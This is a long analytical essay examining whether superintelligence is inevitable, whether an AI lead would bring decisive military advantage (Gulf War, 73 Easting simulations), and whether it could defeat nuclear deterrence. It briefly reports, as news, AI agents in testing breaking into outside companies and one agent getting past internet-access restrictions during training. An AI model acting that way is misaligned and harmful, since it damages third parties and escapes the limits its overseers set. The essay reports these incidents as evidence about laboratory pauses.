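Dafoe's argument applies most strongly over long periods and across many societies. He thinks people have real choices locally and in the short run. His argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI than to the claim that somebody will do so by 2030.

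The argument also depends on how strong the competition is. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have given up guns for so long. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although a warning about falling behind an adversary can still persuade a government to act. For AI, commercial pressure may be stronger than military pressure, since a company with an inferior model can lose customers within months. But few companies can afford to train the largest models, and Dafoe's mechanism works best when there are so many competitors that somebody is always willing to go ahead. With only a few, each one's decision matters more, and it is at least easier for them to talk to each other.

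Finally, the technology has to benefit the society that adopts it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, its builders lose along with everyone else, and competition gives them no good reason to build it. They may still build it by mistake. Dafoe allows for a similar failure, in which a civilisation outcompetes its neighbours but cannot sustain its environment. He expects such a civilisation to fail eventually and others to replace it. But if the first failure with superintelligence were global, there might be no others left to do so.

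Researchers worked out how to train neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make the method useful. Dafoe also argues that once they were, any doctoral student could experiment with it, so someone was likely to find the breakthroughs within a fairly narrow period. Maas suggests instead that early funding and hardware favoured another approach to AI and may have delayed neural networks by decades. Dafoe's account seems more convincing for ideas that a student can test on a cheap computer than for systems that need enormous data centres, which a government could find and close.

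### The bomb, and weapons that governments gave up

Situational Awareness quotes the physicist James Chadwick, who thought the atomic bomb was inevitable. He reasoned that the ideas behind it could not stay secret because "everybody would think about them before long". He was right that a bomb was possible, and several countries have since built one.

But Nazi Germany, the country his colleagues feared most, was not close to building a bomb. German scientists had started a uranium project in 1939, but in 1942 the army concluded that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the work. A small programme continued, aimed mainly at a reactor, but it had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked with Chadwick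 in Liverpool, left the American project when he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed.

Aschenbrenner credits Chadwick's 1941 report on the inevitability of the bomb with finally spurring the Manhattan Project into action. If so, the prediction helped bring about what it predicted. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has real consequences. In Chadwick's defense, the basic physics was public by 1939, and another country would probably have built the bomb eventually. But that might not have happened until the 1950s, and in 1941 the question was whether Hitler would have one during the war.

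States have abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that, by Maas's count, they undertook or considered. This is strong evidence against the idea that competition forces every country to acquire the most powerful weapon available, but much weaker evidence against premise 1, which requires only one builder. Many of the countries that stopped could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Britain or Japan might make the same choice about superintelligence, but the United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them.

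Biological weapons are a better test because a superpower gave them up. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, in the middle of the Cold War and before any treaty required it to. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. So a great power can abstain while its rival continues, which Aschenbrenner thinks would be too dangerous for America to do with AI. The Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage over the United States. But American leaders knew they could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Generals had also long doubted that germs would be much use in battle, whereas almost nobody who expects superintelligence doubts that it will be useful.

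One of Maas's cases concerns AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. The case shows that a government can lose interest in AI, but it is a poor model for restraint, because DARPA did not act out of fear and other researchers carried on when computing became cheap enough.

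Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint has worked because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but overlook the ones that nobody built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This correction is useful, but it can go too far. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but batteries were also a serious limitation. Dafoe thinks that many claims of this kind are overstated and that the winning technology was usually better. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis.

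He is not optimistic about AI either. Restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned no money during development, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, which neither Teller nor the germ-warfare laboratories could do.

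Restraint might be easier than this implies. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent invention much more easily than copying. Invention needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the hope of profit, and few countries have all of these. Once a technology exists, others can see that it works and copy the design. If that is right, the best time to stop superintelligence is before anyone has built it, and a decision by the few leading countries would have a large effect. The argument is weaker if the leading countries already have similar capabilities, because a rival might then build superintelligence without copying.

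### The laboratories' pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind of training on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another of its agents got past restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

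Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that competition leaves companies some choice. Two of the leading laboratories stopped valuable work though no law or treaty required it, and OpenAI gave up a release that would presumably have earned it a lot of money. But two weeks is only about a sixth of the time models take, at METR's rate of progress, to double the length of tasks they can complete. The companies were also dealing with failures of their own systems, which is a much easier reason to stop than a danger to the world.

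The pauses are not evidence that rivals would stop too. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within a week or so of OpenAI's second pause, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Companies prepare such releases months ahead, so these dates are weak evidence of how a competitor would respond to a year-long pause. The pauses also did not test what a Chinese company would do.

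### Whether the effects follow from the technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI could keep improving without quickly transforming the world. By "normal" they mean that people will keep control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

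Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use them. A hospital can buy a model in a day but may need years to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the effects of more capable models, good or bad, to unfold over decades because there are so many bottlenecks along the way. He and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They offer their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

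If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, premise 2 is doubtful even if Aschenbrenner's dates are correct, because an army also has to buy, test and learn to use what a laboratory invents. Aschenbrenner's answer is that a "drop-in remote worker" would do much of the adapting for the organisation. The break-in at Hugging Face is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because OpenAI's agents did damage in the outside world before any customer had adopted them. Their argument seems stronger for the benefits of AI, which usually require an organisation to change, than for harms that a system can cause on its own.

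Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended and refined the view in their newsletter, renamed AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. *At a glance* summarizes the May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan added the condition that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as recursively self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

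Aschenbrenner predicts that discontinuity, so much of the dispute is about whether AI can take over AI research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their own headline for the work that agents can't do such research "yet". Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

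## Does a lead in AI win wars?

Suppose AI does take over AI research, and superintelligence follows within a few years. Premise 2 is that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner argues for this in four steps: automated researchers, much faster weapons development, automated factories, and a military force that no rival can resist. The first step happens almost entirely inside data centres. Critics doubt that AI would speed up the later steps nearly as much, because they also need test ranges, assembly lines and trained soldiers.

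### From automated research to military force

The leading country would begin with billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human ones. They would need chips and electricity, but once the data centres existed, a government could move researchers from software to weapons without training anyone.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade. A country would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Each year would bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 ordinary years, which is about the lead he thinks the United States had over Iraq in 1991. He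 also says a one-year lead could be enough, but at the same rate it would be worth only about ten.

This step needs testing. Computer simulations can replace some experiments, but engineers still have to fire a new missile to see whether it works, and build another if it fails. The armed forces also have to change. A country that got tanks one year and jet fighters two years later would be retraining its soldiers before most of them had mastered the tanks.

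Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over factory work and factories to multiply quickly, turning out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If the economy grew 30 percent a year, which he considers possible, it would be 2.2 times as large after three years and almost 14 times as large after ten. A country with a three-year lead would therefore have better weapon designs but not overwhelming numbers, unless weapons production grew much faster than the rest of the economy.

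An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that physical work will remain the bottleneck, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that complicated games are often easier for machines than ordinary physical tasks. An AI could design a brilliant aircraft, but the manufacturer would still have to find raw materials, change its assembly lines and hire skilled workers, because general-purpose robots are clumsy. A more optimistic article in Small Wars Journal points out that people were already objecting that bottlenecks would slow AI when the first essays predicting AGI appeared. Progress since then is a good reason to distrust predictions that software will stall, but it is much weaker evidence about assembly lines. If AI also solves robotics, as Aschenbrenner expects, the objection becomes much weaker, though ordinary factories would still have to build the first robots.

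Armed forces can adopt some kinds of AI quickly. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon launched its internal platform for generative AI only 54 days after the order to do so. Within about six months the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the department's people, and they had made 100,000 custom AI agents. But staff can start using a chatbot without any change in how the military fights, and the achievements that CNAS lists, such as processing 11 million documents, sound mostly like office work.

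Delays do not by themselves cancel a lead. If two countries each need four years to turn a design into a deployed weapon, the one that starts two years earlier still finishes two years earlier. However, it gets no military benefit from the design during those four years, and it has to stay ahead the whole time. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he argues that a decisive advantage would not require anything godlike.

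He also describes a shorter route that mostly avoids factories. If the intelligence explosion is fast, the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, before anyone deploys them widely. They could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, direct a limited number of drones against its leaders, or design biological weapons. Of these, only hacking needs almost no physical production. His claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive therefore depends much more on hacking than his claim about a lead of a few years does.

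### The Gulf War of 1991

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead wins wars is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

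These figures are roughly right. American Heritage also gives 100 hours for the ground war, and counts 147 Americans killed in action. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240 dead out of 795,000 troops. The totals probably differ because some include accidents. Biddle's figures for the Iraqi tanks lost to bombing and those the main American corps destroyed on the ground add up to about 3,200.

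Two details are misleading, though. Nearly six weeks of bombing preceded the 100 hours and destroyed almost half of Iraq's tanks in the area. Aschenbrenner also writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, but Biddle finds that it clearly outnumbered them overall, with the two sides about equal in some of the main battles. The coalition's losses were still unusually low. It lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, and even the best published forecast of its losses was three times too high.

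Biddle, who was then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, agrees that this needs explaining but thinks technology alone can't explain it. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back. That is more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. American marines attacked in tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights or advanced armour of the army's M1A1s, and lost fewer tanks than the army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lose to skilled opponents simulating an enemy with T-72s, the tank that Iraq's best units used.

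He doesn't think Iraqi incompetence alone can explain it either. Israel in 1967 and Britain in the Falklands in 1982 also faced much less skilled armies, but both lost soldiers at at least ten times the coalition's rate. He thinks the two causes multiplied each other. Iraqi troops made mistakes that would have been only moderately harmful against earlier weapons but were fatal against the coalition's new ones.

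Two of these mistakes mattered most in his analysis. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled loose sand around theirs. The piles did not stop incoming rounds, and in a flat desert they showed attackers where to aim. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Many crews had left their tanks because of the bombing. When the first shells landed, some apparently thought it was another air raid and ran for the shelters.

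### The simulated battle

The Battle of 73 Easting took place in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. One American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle.

Researchers later reconstructed the fighting minute by minute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army re-ran it on a computer under changed conditions. Biddle used these runs to test his explanation. The runs varied American thermal sights, which can see through a sandstorm, and American control of the air, which had kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks. They also corrected one or both Iraqi mistakes. In the last run, a poorly coordinated American force arrived strung out instead of together.

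| Run | American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Thermal sights and air control | Exposed positions, no warning | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air control | None | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air control | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air control | Exposed positions | About 2 |
| D | Air control only | Exposed positions | 39 |
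| E | Air control only | Exposed positions, no warning | 16 |
| F | Neither | Exposed positions, no warning | 40 |
| G | Both, with a strung-out formation | Exposed positions, no warning | More than 25 |

Run A gives the clearest support for Biddle's view. With both mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The Americans still had better sights, but the Iraqi tanks were below ground level and came up to fire only when their crews could see a target. In the sandstorm, that meant fighting at close range, where the sights were much less useful.

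Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little when both sides are skilled. If he is right, an American lead in AI would be worth much more against an army like Iraq's than against one that hides its forces well, keeps its units informed and coordinates them.

Runs B and C support Aschenbrenner's argument better. With either mistake left in place, the Americans won with almost as few losses as in reality. Biddle accepts that a defender must be nearly free of errors to resist such an attacker, and that the standard rises as the attacker's technology improves. Few real armies meet that standard. An AI that could search for mistakes across a whole front would probably find some, even in a competent enemy.

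AI might also supply some of the skill. Biddle treats skill and technology as separate causes, which made sense for tanks, because a better tank doesn't make its crew more skilled. But an AI that planned attacks and coordinated artillery would improve both at once. It could do the same for a defender. An army wouldn't need superintelligence to avoid the two mistakes in these runs, failing to dig its tanks in and failing to treat an observer's silence as a warning, so a country well behind the leader might still have AI good enough to prevent them.

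The runs are limited to one battle and one computer model, and they measure vehicles lost, not who wins the war. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answers the political scientist Daryl Press, who argued that superior technology and superior skill were each enough to produce a one-sided victory in 1991. Press pointed to the Battle of Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the M1 tank's armour would have protected it however well the Iraqis had fought. Biddle replies that at least 76 Iraqi tanks there shot very poorly, scoring between 4 and 11 hits in total at point-blank range, but still destroyed four M1s.

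Biddle also objects that Press answered the easier question of why the coalition won, when the surprise was how few people it lost. Both questions matter for Aschenbrenner's argument. A victory with heavy casualties might be enough to decide a war, but he claims that a country with superintelligence could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties. The Gulf War supports that stronger claim only if the technology would have worked as well against a better army.

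### Limited wars

American strategists came out of the 1990s with great confidence in air power. *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* traces some of this confidence to Bosnia and Kosovo, where bombing seemed to have succeeded, although substantial local forces were also operating on the ground. The war in Afghanistan went very differently from those two wars.

In an essay criticising AGI realism, the international relations student Conrad Kunadu uses Afghanistan to argue that a technological advantage has rarely been necessary or sufficient for military dominance. The American economy was nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, and American forces had better technology of every kind. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, but it left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power.

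Kunadu thinks the United States probably could have won in Afghanistan if it had used all its resources and accepted every political and humanitarian consequence, perhaps for less than it actually spent. But this was a limited war, in which a country commits only part of its strength to a particular political aim. Most wars are limited, though the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars were exceptions. In a limited war, the result often depends on how much each side is willing to spend and suffer, and the weaker side usually cares more because it is fighting at home.

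This is a good argument against expecting superintelligence to settle every dispute, but Aschenbrenner mainly worries about a war with China over who will dominate the world. Kunadu agrees that technology would be critical in a total war, but he thinks such a war is unlikely and that preparing for it would make China expect an attack.

The larger difficulty is that AI could change how much a country has to commit to a war. A government that can send machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, so voters may tolerate a longer war. Kunadu thinks nobody should be highly confident in this objection, and adds that the United States could get much of the same benefit from AI's economic gains, because a richer country can afford wars more easily. He argues that neither side gained an overwhelming military advantage in the Cold War, but America's growing economic lead helped it pay for allies, weapons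 and proxy wars for longer than the Soviet Union could. He concedes in the comments on his essay that a country with a large enough lead might win without committing much, but this assumes that armed forces could expand their power to attack at very little cost. So his argument, like the others, depends partly on how fast factories could turn designs into weapons.

Easy victories on the battlefield would still leave the problem of governing afterwards. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in his essay on AGI and war (2025, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*) that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. He doubts that AI propaganda would make this much easier, because no message, however well written, persuades people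 to act against their core interests, and people who suspect that a machine wrote it may resist even harder.

Aschenbrenner warns in his chapter that a dictator could use robotic police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection. An occupying army could presumably use the same tools. That would make occupation easier, but only for a government willing to use them, and his case for American leadership depends on the United States being unwilling to.

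### Prediction and judgement

Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI close to zero, has a separate argument about what AI can do for an army. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) treat AI as a cheap source of prediction. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as working out from a blurred image whether a vehicle is a tank. Judgement means deciding what different outcomes are worth, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many to accept in destroying that tank.

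When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. If the price of bread falls, people buy more bread and more butter to go with it. Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto, and Lindsay think cheap prediction will increase the demand for judgement in the same way, because someone has to decide what to do about each prediction.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that AI's effect on a military task depends on how good the data is and how clear the goals are. Machines should do best at logistics and administration, which have plenty of data and clear goals. People should keep the advantage in strategy and command, where reliable data is scarce and the choices are hard. In targeting, a machine with a clear goal but poor data might fire on civilians or its own side. Intelligence and planning involve a lot of data but difficult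 choices, so people and machines should work together on them.

Prediction is hard in war because the enemy tries to make it fail. If an army's AI gets good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will present it with a different one. The opponent can also plant false data, spread disinformation or try to divide the army from its allies. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars between armies with AI to be longer and less decisive, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expects. They also ask whether the Chinese army has the technical skill, flexibility and experience to use AI well, which is a reason for Americans to worry somewhat less about a Chinese lead.

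Their original argument was about a narrower technology than AGI. In 2020 they wrote that recent progress in AI came from machine learning, not from any advance towards automating the human mind. In 2025 Lindsay extended the argument to AGI. He divides military decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can now help with orienting, but he thinks the judgement behind all these steps remains "as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age".

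The AI agents of 2026 make this argument harder to accept as it stands. They can work for hours on a task and choose the intermediate steps themselves, so people no longer have to make a decision after every prediction. Some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement may also be prediction. If an AI has seen enough of a general's decisions, it might predict fairly reliably what the general would want in a new situation. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can specify their judgement in advance, one human decision can cover many cases. Somebody still has to choose what the war is for and what losses are acceptable, but a handful of people could do that for a very large automated force.

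OpenAI's agents also illustrate the danger of delegating too much to AI. They were technically competent when they broke into Hugging Face, but choosing a real company as a target was disastrous for OpenAI. If a general's drones made a similar choice, he could find himself at war with a neutral country. This is a strong reason to keep people involved, but their involvement reduces the speed that makes AI attractive.

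Commanders may feel unable to wait for human judgement, even when it is valuable. Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS, told 80,000 Hours that if an enemy's machines made worse decisions but made them faster, other armies would feel pressure to speed up too. He compares this with stock trading, where people can't intervene within milliseconds and automated trading has caused sudden crashes.

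### Why the size of the advantage is uncertain

Weisiger accepts that AGI would probably bring real military advantages, but thinks people can't know in advance exactly what they would be and can easily overstate them. An AGI could make better decisions than people and make them faster, but he sees limits to both advantages.

Better decisions help less against an unpredictable opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, even the most intelligent player can expect to win only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Armies also vary what they do so that no single plan reliably beats them. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about its main attack, but if the Allies had realised sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. Even the best plan an AGI could have found would still have been a gamble. This is a good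 point about strategy, but unpredictability does not help a country whose weapons are far worse, because it stops an opponent from guessing the next move without making that move any stronger.

Weisiger thinks hacking is the likeliest area for a dramatic advantage, which fits Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months. But even Russia has not disabled Ukraine by hacking, though it had every reason to use all its abilities. Many critical systems are also air-gapped, meaning they aren't connected to any outside network, and he says an AGI would have no reliable way around that. He may be too confident, because spies can carry malicious software into these systems. Still, even a large advantage in hacking would fall far short of leaving an enemy defenceless.

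Speed could matter more on the battlefield, where swarms of drones might overwhelm a local defence. But in Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. Any weapon that works well becomes a target, so an army has to keep replacing it, and the rate of production limits how much AI can achieve. Weisiger expects AGI to widen the gap between advanced and backward armies, but to give a smaller advantage over an advanced army that lacks it. Many of the benefits of speed should also arrive well before AGI. He adds that AI could make well-supplied defences even harder to attack, and does not think it would remove the protection that nuclear weapons give.

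Scharre expects a bigger transformation than Weisiger does. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) describes a possible "battlefield singularity", when AI replaces people in much of the military and war becomes too fast and complex for them to follow. But he does not assume that the United States would benefit most. In an article on the recent conflict with Iran, Scharre (2026) argues that America's technological dominance is waning. The United States used to have long leads in stealth and precision weapons, but affordable drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and even to non-state groups.

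Aschenbrenner had drawn the opposite lesson from Iran. As a recent example of what better technology can do, he cited Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, "99%" of which Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted. Both may be right about the fighting they describe. Defenders with excellent interceptors can stop one large attack, but may struggle if the enemy can keep making cheap weapons. If Scharre is right that drones and AI now favour whoever can afford large numbers, manufacturing capacity matters as much as having the best model. Aschenbrenner himself says that China is better than the United States at building things.

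Scharre's argument is about weapons that already exist and that many countries can buy or copy. It does not rule out a later invention that only one country has, but it suggests that being first to develop a technology is a poor predictor of who will gain most from it once it becomes cheap.

### The reply that history is a poor guide

AGI realists' best reply is that none of these cases involved a lead as large as the one they expect. Aschenbrenner argues that a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, whereas superintelligence would improve every kind of weapon at once, along with the industry that makes them. In the article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Zweibelson goes further and predicts an immediate and total disruption of war and strategic thought.

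Biddle's evidence is less useful if the technological gap is that large. An Iraqi T-72 could destroy an M1 if its crew got a shot at the side, so skill made a difference. An army from 1914 could dig perfect trenches and still be unable to hit a modern bomber at high altitude. A long enough lead could produce a weapon that is nearly invulnerable, as Press wrongly believed the M1 was. Biddle warned that his conclusions came from the technology of 1991 and that future weapons might overturn them.

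The reply shows that past wars can't rule out a decisive lead, but not that a lead in AI would become a decisive lead in deployed weapons. Testing, manufacturing and military organisation could slow that step. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has had comparatively little rigorous study, so the question is hard to settle.

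Aschenbrenner also can't dismiss history entirely, because he relies on it. If superintelligence is too different from earlier technologies for Afghanistan or 73 Easting to be informative, the coalition's victory in 1991 is also weak evidence for his view. His case would then rest on the forecast that automated researchers and factories could produce a century of military progress in under ten years, and no country has yet come close to that.

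## Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. If Saddam Hussein could have destroyed New York after losing his army, the coalition might not have attacked, however good its tanks were. Russia and China can do that today, so premise 2 requires more than the ability to win battles. As long as a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons, a rival cannot coerce it at will, whatever other technology the rival has.

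The political scientist James Fearon argues in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can force a weaker one to do. Before nuclear weapons, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. An AI boom that made America ten times richer would not change this unless it also removed North Korea's ability to retaliate.

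Nuclear deterrence mainly protects what a country cares about most. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent. A country with a lead in AI might therefore win a border war without being able to dictate terms to China.

### What a disarming strike needs

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The United States keeps its weapons in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies on submarines alone.

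Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could overcome these protections in a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. They went through the problem in more detail in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to do all of the following:

1. Find every submarine, and keep track of it until a weapon arrives.
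2. Find every mobile launcher, and any bombers or warheads the enemy has hidden.
3. Hit every silo almost directly.
4. Do all of this at nearly the same moment, before the enemy's leaders can see the attack coming and launch first. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.
5. Intercept whatever the enemy still manages to launch.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single one that survived an attack could destroy most of the attacker's large cities.

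### The arithmetic of near-perfection

If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the outcomes are independent, one target survives on average. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance against each target.

A larger arsenal is harder to destroy completely, even if every weapon in it is vulnerable. If there were ten targets instead of 100, the same attacker would have about a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. A lead in AI could therefore threaten North Korea's deterrent well before it threatened Russia's.

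Real targets share weaknesses, so their chances of survival are not independent. Suppose all 100 launchers wait for orders from one command network, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling it permanently. On average, one launcher can still fire, but the chance that none can rises to 99 percent, from 37 percent when the targets are independent. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, the attacker faces the whole arsenal rather than a few launchers.

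Command networks are therefore an attractive target. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, technological change over the past few decades has made nuclear forces, and especially their command systems, easier to destroy. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

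Destroying the network might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. A successful hack might only delay retaliation, and the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons.

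Shared weaknesses can also ruin an attack. If the attacker uses one AI system to recognise submarines and the enemy works out how to fool it, the same trick may work in every ocean. An attacker who estimated the chance of success by multiplying 100 probabilities, as if they were independent, would overlook this risk.

### Ways to find and destroy an arsenal

Aschenbrenner's case that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence relies on better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and missile defences. In Situational Awareness, he imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also mentions new technologies, such as a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely. He does not estimate how likely any of these is to work. The drones would be little use against a submarine already on patrol.

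Better evidence comes from research on weapons that have nothing to do with AGI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was already making arsenals harder to hide and protect. ("Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's weapons, not its cities.) *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for International Security, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

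Greater accuracy has removed much of the protection that concrete gave missile silos. An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and 20 in 2017. At the 2017 rate, an attacker that sent three warheads at each silo would have about an 82 percent chance of destroying all 200, if the warheads' failures were independent. That attack would take 600 warheads and would not destroy submarines.

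Lieber and Press also think hiding has become harder. In 1991 the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and processes their data much faster. They add that at times during the Cold War the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the navy was better at this than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But he does not think the United States was ever close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

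This research gives Aschenbrenner's claim some support, because it shows that a deterrent can become vulnerable without superintelligence. But Lieber and Press conclude that countries can still protect their weapons by deploying them carefully. They expect the gap to widen between strong nuclear powers, which can afford this, and weak ones, which will struggle. China, for example, has much more money to spend on the problem than North Korea.

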